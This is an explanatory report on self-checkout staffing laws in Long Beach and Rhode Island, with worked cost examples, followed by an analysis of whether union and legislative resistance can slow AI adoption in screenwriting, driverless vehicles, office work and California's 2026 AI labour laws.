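Grocers object that lawmakers are interfering in decisions that shops are better placed to make, and that customers will pay more as a result. Daniel Conway, a lobbyist for the California Grocers Association, told an Assembly committee that a state self-checkout bill was "a clear example of why Californians pay the highest prices for groceries", according to LAist. Store operators in Long Beach called the city's ordinance a thinly veiled attempt to make them hire more union labour, the Long Beach Post reports. The local Chamber of Commerce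 asked for 150 days to prepare, but the council gave shops far less.

Long Beach had little evidence that theft justified the law. Modica (2025), the city manager, told the council in the memo *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* that the city had no data on thefts at self-checkout. Reported shoplifting rose from 1,705 cases in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but it was already falling before the ordinance, from 819 cases in the early months of 2024 to 753 in the same months of 2025. California had also just introduced tougher penalties for theft, so a further fall after September 2025 would not show that the ordinance worked.

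SB 442's findings relied on the shrink figures from Grabango, which was selling a rival technology.

Supporters had a legal reason to emphasise theft. A California city can regulate private businesses to protect health, safety and welfare, and Modica advised the council that the rule needed a reasonable factual link to public safety. The grocers were probably right that jobs were also a motive, since the union said so openly. The safety argument could still be true, because both attendants and retailers told Beck that staffing affects losses.

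The grocers' warning about prices is plausible but easy to exaggerate. A second attendant costs the example supermarket $104,000 a year. If the machines handle 41% of its sales, as in Hopkins's study, the supermarket's total sales are about $12.2 million a year. Passing on the full cost would raise its prices by about 0.9%, or 90 cents on a $100 purchase.

### What happened in Long Beach

The ordinance covers roughly 19 businesses. Besides the staffing ratio, it limits self-checkout to 15 items and bans customers from using it for certain locked or security-tagged goods. People can sue a shop that breaks the rules, so the city does not have to enforce them. Modica had recommended this arrangement, estimating that enforcement by the city would take three to five more employees and cost $500,000 to $1 million.

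Albertsons, which owns Vons, responded by closing self-checkout at all four Vons supermarkets in the city and at one Albertsons. The company confirmed the closures, according to an article reproduced by UFCW Local 99. The Belmont Shore Vons may have reopened its machines quickly, because about two months later the Long Beach Post described them as having stayed open. By then, workers at the downtown Vons expected the company to remove theirs altogether.

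The closures continued, and in August 2026 the city reported on interviews with managers and company representatives from 13 of the affected shops. Ten had closed self-checkout completely and the other three had restricted it, according to Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*. Those ten are about half of all the shops the law covers, and others may have closed theirs too. Some retailers also said the law made them more cautious about opening new shops in the city.

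This is the strongest evidence so far that a staffing law can hold self-checkout back, but the staffing ratio may not have been the main reason for the closures. On its sign, Vons blamed the ban on locked items. A spokesman for the grocers' association said that a razor blade might be locked up in one shop but not in another, and that the machine had to account for the difference. The 15-item limit also caused trouble, because loose produce and bottle deposits could each count as separate items.

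Two comparisons also weaken the case that the ratio led Albertsons to close its machines. Ralphs, which belongs to Kroger, kept its machines open for at least the first two months under the same ordinance. The UFCW had also already won largely similar restrictions in its 2025 contracts with Albertsons, Kroger and other grocers in the region, although those contracts did not appear to ban locked items. If the contracts included a comparable ratio, Albertsons had accepted it elsewhere without closing all its machines. Albertsons might also have closed the machines to discourage other cities from copying the law, though the closures did not deter Costa Mesa or Santa Ana.

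The effect on workers is harder to judge. Derek Smith, political director of UFCW Local 324, pointed out that the ordinance allowed shops to close self-checkout, and he hoped they would put more people back on staffed lanes. Several managers told the city that they had more staff around the checkouts. Union representatives reported a lighter workload, better service and safer shops.

But the managers also reported longer queues, which suggests that some shops did not add enough cashiers to replace the machines. A worker at the downtown Vons said that the shop was regularly short of staff and that several colleagues routinely worked overtime. The worker also said staffing had been getting worse for a year, so the ordinance cannot be the only cause.

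The city's report summarises what employers and unions said, though both have a stake in the findings, and does not measure hours, theft or prices. A before-and-after comparison of payroll hours in Long Beach and a neighbouring city without the law would be far more useful, particularly if it included the shops that closed their self-service checkouts.

### The example supermarket with a staffing ratio

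A staffing ratio might in some cases be enough to make a shop give up on self-checkout. The example supermarket has six stations and one attendant, and Long Beach's rule would require a second attendant during all 100 opening hours a week.

- Yearly gain: $146,000 − $104,000 for the second attendant = $42,000
- Payback: $120,000 ÷ $42,000 = 2.9 years, or about 34 months

On these figures, a staffing ratio is more likely to prevent new installations than to close existing ones. A shop that has not yet bought the machines might well decide that nearly three years is too long to wait for its money back. But a shop that already has them cannot recover most of the $120,000 by switching them off, so it should keep them as long as they bring in anything.

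The other rules and the rate of theft can change that.

| Situation with one attendant per three stations | Yearly gain | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Extra shrink of 1% | $42,000 | 34 months |
| Extra shrink of 2.5% | −$33,000 | Never |
| Item limit cuts the machines' business by a third | −$45,000 | Never |
| Three stations closed for the quietest 40 hours a week | $84,000 | 17 months |

With extra shrink of 2.5%, the shop would save money by closing the machines. It could still break even by keeping them open if the second attendant prevented about a quarter of the $125,000 in extra losses. An attendant might prevent that much, but a shop would have to try it to find out.

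The third row shows how an item limit adds to the effect of a ratio. It assumes that customers with large baskets take a third of the machines' business back to the staffed lanes. The stations then replace only 200 hours of cashiers' work, the same number of hours that the two attendants work, so the shop saves no labour but still has to pay for maintenance and shrink. The gain disappears once the machines lose about 16% of their business. Together, the Long Beach rules could therefore lead a shop to close machines that it would have kept under the ratio alone.

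The last row shows how a shop could reduce the effect. The ratio applies to the stations in use, so a shop can close three of them when trade is slow and send the second attendant to other work. This assumes that the other three can handle everyone who wants to use them.

### Why Rhode Island's rule is different

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires one staffed lane to be open for every three self-checkout stations in operation. An employee watching the machines cannot have other duties, so the attendant cannot also count as the cashier. The ratio does not apply before 8am or after 8pm, or during emergencies and severe weather alerts.

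Under Rhode Island's law, a shop with six self-checkout stations can have a single attendant, provided that two cashiers are working at staffed lanes. The grocery union describes the law as requiring one worker for every three stations (UFCW, 2026), which makes it sound more like Long Beach's rule than it is.

For the example supermarket, the law would probably cost nothing. Its checkouts took 800 staff hours a week before the machines were installed. The machines replaced 300, which leaves 500 hours at the staffed lanes, or an average of five lanes open. The shop needs only two to comply, so it would keep its gain of $146,000.

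The Rhode Island law does little to slow a shop's first few machines, but it makes eliminating staffed lanes expensive. A shop with 12 self-checkout stations and two staffed lanes would have to either open two more lanes for 12 hours a day or switch off six stations. The extra lanes would require 168 hours of work a week, or about $175,000 a year, although the new cashiers would take over some of the machines' customers.

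The law also leaves out some large retailers. It covers only businesses that earn most of their gross income from groceries, which it defines to include household goods such as detergent. Legal Newsline states that Walmart and Target are both covered, but the law names neither company. Target sells too much clothing, electronics and furniture to qualify easily. Walmart is more likely to be covered, because groceries bring in more than half of its American sales.

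Reports of the fines differ as well. Nawrocki (2026) puts them at a full shift's wages, up to $1,000 a day. The enacted Senate text sets them at the wages for one four-hour shift, at the shop's highest hourly rate for a clerk, up to $500 a day. The matching House bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly has the same terms. The first violation brings only a written warning.

These fines are low enough that breaking the law could be cheaper than obeying it. At $20 an hour, a shop that leaves one required lane unstaffed from 8am to 8pm saves $240 in wages and pays a fine of $80. The $500 maximum would matter only if a clerk earned more than $125 an hour. A separate clause is the stronger deterrent. If a shop still has not complied 30 days after receiving notice of a violation, it also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices, which exposes it to further penalties.

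## Whether the pattern carries over to AI

California's self-checkout bill failed in August 2026. A month later the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven of the nine bills on AI at work that unions had asked for. Unions have also helped keep driverless taxis out of several American states, and in 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. Resistance has already affected where some employers can use AI, and on what terms. It is less clear that resistance can slow the technology across the economy.

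### How writers on AI use the precedents

People who expect resistance to fail usually cite the Luddites. The blog post *Luddites Didn't Stop Industrial Machinery; Cognitive Workers Won't Stop AI* (2026) argues that fears about AI repeat earlier fears about the personal computer and the internet, and that the only difference may be which workers feel threatened. But an American lorry driver can vote, join a legal union and sue the state, whereas the Luddites could not vote and their government sent troops against them.

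Some opponents of worker resistance evidently think it could work. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, disputes the claim that British workers waited more than half a century to benefit from industrialisation. ITIF worries that legislators who believe that claim will have no reason to speed up AI.

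Campanella (2023) thinks the medieval craft guilds are a better comparison than the Luddites, and argues that resistance by powerful incumbents was a major factor in past periods of slow growth. The closest modern equivalent to a guild is a licensed profession. According to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), one of the state's new laws forbids lawyers to hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. Whatever its purpose, the rule also protects lawyers from a cheaper competitor. Elected governments might also block AI for fear of losing office, much as the rulers Frey describes blocked machines for fear of riots.

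Others expect AI to spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with resistance. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a "patient" camp that expects unreliable systems, made-up answers and the difficulty of reorganising firms to slow adoption. This is close to the explanation for AT&T's slow move to automatic telephone exchanges. *The jobs apocalypse* claims more broadly that no technology has ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time, but it concedes that advances in AI could make the past a poor guide.

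### AI compared with self-checkout

The comparison depends on the kind of AI. Workers who want to resist driverless taxis, which run on public roads, are in a very different position from those who want to resist office software that drafts text, writes code or answers customers.

The example supermarket had to spend $120,000 before it saved anything, but an office can start using AI with a subscription. If labour costs $40 an hour, a $30 monthly subscription pays for itself once it saves an employee 45 minutes a month. Workers have little chance to hold up such a small purchase, which favours the view that resistance fails. However, reorganising a business around AI takes much longer than buying it, which favours the fourth view, that practical obstacles determine the pace of automation.

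Head office decides whether a shop gets self-checkout, but employees often decide for themselves whether to use office AI, sometimes without telling anyone, so they can easily refuse quietly. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. However, the survey counted refusing to use the tools as sabotage, and Writer benefits if managers believe they need help with adoption. Individual refusal is also hard to keep up. The mill owners Hobsbawm described bought machines because they feared their rivals, and a copywriter who won't use AI may have to compete with colleagues who do. This too favours the first view, at least where AI makes people noticeably faster.

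A city council can count self-checkout stations and attendants, and it can see an empty driver's seat, but it can't easily tell how much of a report a program wrote or whether a team of eight would otherwise have had ten people. Staffing ratios therefore suit taxis much better than offices. This makes the second view, that organised workers can cause long delays, more plausible for vehicles and the first view more plausible for office work.

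Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and programmers, marketers and designers rarely do. Screenwriters and actors are an exception, and because they can stop a production, they can bargain over AI much as the New York printers bargained over computers. Their case supports the third view. Taxi drivers have to rely on politics for influence, because a strike would not stop driverless taxis and might even send them more passengers.

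It also matters whether the work can be moved elsewhere. A supermarket in Ohio cannot have its customers served by a cashier in India, but a software firm can move programming there. A state that restricts office AI may lose some of the work to places that do not, as Ricardo warned. Driving has to happen where the passengers are, so a local ban on driverless taxis is much harder to escape.

The last difference is how fast the technology improves. A self-checkout station still follows roughly the steps in Howard Schneider's 1992 patent, whereas AI developers release better models every few months, and customers often get them without installing anything. Rapid improvement weakens the fourth view, because an error that puts an employer off this year may be rare next year. Its effect on bargaining is less obvious. If each year's delay costs an employer more, workers who can cause a delay can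 ask for more in return. But workers can lose that power as the technology improves, as happened when managers and office staff became able to operate newspaper equipment.

### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, struck from 2 May to 27 September 2023. Pay was a larger issue than AI, but the agreement that ended the strike included some of the first detailed contract terms on generative AI:

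- Text that AI produces does not count as literary or source material. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft to work from therefore cannot use the draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit.
- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.
- The studio must tell a writer if any material it supplies came from AI.
- The guild kept the right to argue that studios may not train AI on writers' scripts.

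The agreement also set a minimum size for most writers' rooms, the teams that write television series. The minimum ranged from three writers for a season of up to six episodes to six writers for 13 or more. This staffing ratio protects jobs however good AI becomes.

The guild took away much of the financial reason to use AI in place of a writer, but it did not ban AI, and writers remained free to use it themselves. These are changes to terms, as the third view predicts. The guild could win them because the studios depended on its members and because actors also stopped work from July. The strike still lasted 148 days, probably in part because studios can stockpile scripts and finished films, whereas newspapers cannot stockpile news.

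The writers approved a successor agreement on 24 April 2026 that runs for four years instead of the usual three, according to *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified its own four-year contract in June, which its leaders say protects members against synthetic actors made with AI. Only about 19% of eligible members voted, and 91.42% of those approved the contract.

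No one went on strike in 2026. The studios had proposed the fourth year because they wanted stability, and SAG-AFTRA (2026) says it agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. It probably helped that the studios remembered from 2023 how much damage a breakdown in talks could do. But AI can change a lot in four years, and the unions now have fewer chances to renegotiate.

Nobody knows how much studios would have used AI in film and television without these agreements, so it is hard to say how much the agreements have slowed it. They do not require studios to commission as many series as before, and they cannot bind people who make films with AI outside the companies that signed.

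### Driverless lorries

Until April 2026, California barred heavy driverless vehicles from its roads. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American lorry drivers, wanted a law keeping a person in the cab even if regulators lifted the ban. CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* describes the 2024 version, which would have required a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more.

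Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2023 and this one in 2024. The Associated Press (2023) reported that his administration had argued the first bill would push companies to leave the state. In his second veto message, he pointed out that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state still prohibiting them. The Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) reports that by October 2025 California's Assembly had passed another bill requiring human operators, and the Teamsters were backing similar bills in Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas.

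Both vetoes were defeats for the union, but driverless lorries stayed off the road because regulators had not finished writing the rules that would allow them. The state adopted those rules in April 2026. In August, almost three years after the first veto, the technology company Kodiak received the first permit to test driverless lorries, according to Herger (2026) in *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the long prohibition partly to union objections. Safety reviews and consultations would have taken time anyway, so the unions were responsible for only some of the delay.

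The Teamsters sued on 5 August to stop the state from enforcing the new rules, which they called "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), the R Street Institute accuses the union of abandoning a long record of adapting to new technology. The industry says driverless lorries would save lives and ease a shortage of drivers (Jenkins, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026). Grocers also cited vacancies when they installed self-checkout. That argument is easier to believe where employers have offered higher pay and still failed to fill jobs.

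### Driverless taxis

Unions have had more success against driverless taxis. By May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had blocked proposals favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* names Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington among the states where the Teamsters helped defeat such bills.

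Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial pilots of driverless cars outside New York City, and withdrew the plan a month later. Massachusetts dropped similar language from an economic development bill in the spring. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, attributes the Massachusetts decision to a meeting between a state official and labour leaders, including some from a new union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers.

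The unions' main advantage was that they only had to stop a bill. Where the law does not already allow driverless cars to carry passengers, the cars cannot do so until the law changes. Unions that want a staffing law for self-checkout, or a ban on some use of office AI, have to get a bill passed, and opponents can stop it at any stage. Mokyr's formula describes this difference, since legislators already decide whether driverless taxis may operate, while employers decide whether to buy office AI unless a new law restricts them.

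The city's taxi lobby and its mayor opposed Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, as well as the unions, and Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, gives them much of the credit for the outcome. Taxi owners have investments to protect, like the station owners who got self-service petrol banned in New Jersey. The companies' spending on lobbying for robotaxis was smaller than their total suggests. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million on lobbying the state in the first half of 2026, but Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports that an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance spent $12.7 million of it.

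These victories haven't stopped the technology nationally either. In June 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities. The result so far resembles that of the petrol bans, with long delays in some states and rapid growth in others.

Illinois may show the consequences of a delay. People have been driving Waymo's cars around Chicago since February 2026 to map the streets, but in mid-November a bill for a pilot programme was still in a House committee, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). The Service Employees International Union, which opposes the cars, estimates that each one replaces about four jobs. That would fit a car that carried passengers day and night, since a 168-hour week equals 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours. The true figure is probably lower, because the cars have to charge and wait for customers, and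 they create some work in depots and control rooms.

Other proposals would allow robotaxis under certain conditions. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that a revised bill in Washington, DC, would cap each company at 200 vehicles and give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. It would also let officials set a ratio of remote operators to cars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a bill that includes a similar ratio and would require remote staff to work in the United States and hold a California driving licence. Without the location requirement, a company could move the remote work abroad.

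Minneapolis has considered a stricter condition, which would require a human behind the wheel. Hughes (2026) argues in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* that the proposal is motivated more by protecting drivers' jobs than by safety. A company that must pay a driver saves almost nothing by automating the car, so the requirement would effectively ban driverless taxis.

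### What California's unions asked for and got

Unions used Newsom's political ambitions to press for the September 2026 laws. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is expected to run for president and that labour leaders told him his decisions on their nine AI bills would affect their support. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health workers. The table shows the two vetoed bills and the main AI laws that unions backed that month, at least one of which was not among the nine.

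| Bill | What it does, or would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers | Signed |
| SB 951 | Adds information about AI to the notices employers must give before mass layoffs | Signed |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems | Signed |
| AB 1331 | Bans most surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
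| AB 1979 | Leaves clinical decisions to licensed health professionals | Signed |
| AB 1609 | Gives customers a human service agent within 15 minutes of a request | Signed |
| SB 928 | Stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI | Signed |
| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people | Signed |
| SB 903 | Would have banned replacing mental health workers with AI | Vetoed |
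| AB 2575 | Would have protected health workers who reject an AI recommendation from retaliation | Vetoed |

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) calls the laws good news but adds that they are among the only ones in the country. Most of them regulate how employers use AI to manage people but do not stop employers from replacing people with it. Of the signed laws in the table, only SB 928 and AB 2148 directly ban replacement. Both cover public education, where the state controls the budget and competition is weak. Newsom vetoed the ban that would have applied to private employers.

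The dismissal law is also weaker than the unions wanted. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025. This one lost an appeals process, the right to sue an employer to make it comply, and its coverage of contractors in the legislature, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that when an employer relies mainly on an automated system, a person must now confirm the decision using other relevant information. That could prevent some unfair dismissals, but a manager who has already decided to cut 50 jobs can easily comply.

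The customer service law, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists among its victories, most resembles the rules for self-checkout. Like Rhode Island's law, it keeps a human option without limiting the number of machines. A company can let AI answer every call first and employ only enough people to serve the customers who insist on one. The law will therefore protect fewer jobs if AI handles complaints well, because fewer customers will insist on a person.

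### What is known about AI and jobs

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or discharge each month.

The count relies on what companies choose to announce. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, because doing so makes the cuts sound like progress. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a dispute with its staff. The count also misses jobs lost through attrition.

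Payroll records can show some of these missing jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers' employment had held up. The loss seems to have fallen mainly on people firms did not hire, as at Andrews's supermarkets. But *The jobs apocalypse* points out that American graduates were struggling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that law, an industry exposed to AI, employs more people than ever. Higher interest rates and the end of a technology hiring boom also hurt young workers at about the same time.

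Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Few workers in these fields belong to unions, as one would expect if unions protected jobs. But AI is also unusually useful in these fields, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

California's SB 951 may produce better data because it requires employers to disclose when AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff. The data will still depend on employers' own accounts and will not capture attrition.

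### Evidence that would show resistance slowing AI

Simply comparing AI use at unionised and non-unionised firms would be a misleading test of whether unions reduce it, because the comparison ignores differences in the work their staff do. Suppose 60% of office workers and 10% of manual workers use AI, whether or not they have a union. If office workers make up 20% of staff at unionised firms and 60% at others, 20% of staff at unionised firms will use AI, compared with 40% elsewhere. Unions would appear to halve AI use even though they had no effect. A fair test would compare people who do the same work in firms of similar size, and would ideally follow them before and after a union won a clause on AI.

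Driverless taxis are a cleaner test, because companies announce where they want to operate and laws change on known dates. If Waymo has mapped a city and hired staff there but has to wait two years for permission, those two years are a reasonable estimate of the delay. A researcher would still need to separate the influence of unions from that of taxi owners and safety concerns, for instance by comparing states with similar taxi industries but unions of different strength.

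California's new laws allow several comparisons for office AI. If companies keep more customer service staff per customer in California than in other states after AB 1609 takes effect, the law is probably protecting jobs. If they also introduce fewer AI agents there, it is slowing the technology too. Researchers could also compare California State University with private universities that teach the same subjects.

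Distinguishing the four views requires measuring both AI use and employment. If AI use and job losses were the same with and without unions, that would support the first view. Lower use in unionised workplaces that lasted for years would support the second, provided the employer had wanted to adopt AI sooner. Equal use with fewer job losses in unionised workplaces would support the third. If AI spread slowly wherever mistakes were expensive, and unions made no difference, that would support the fourth.
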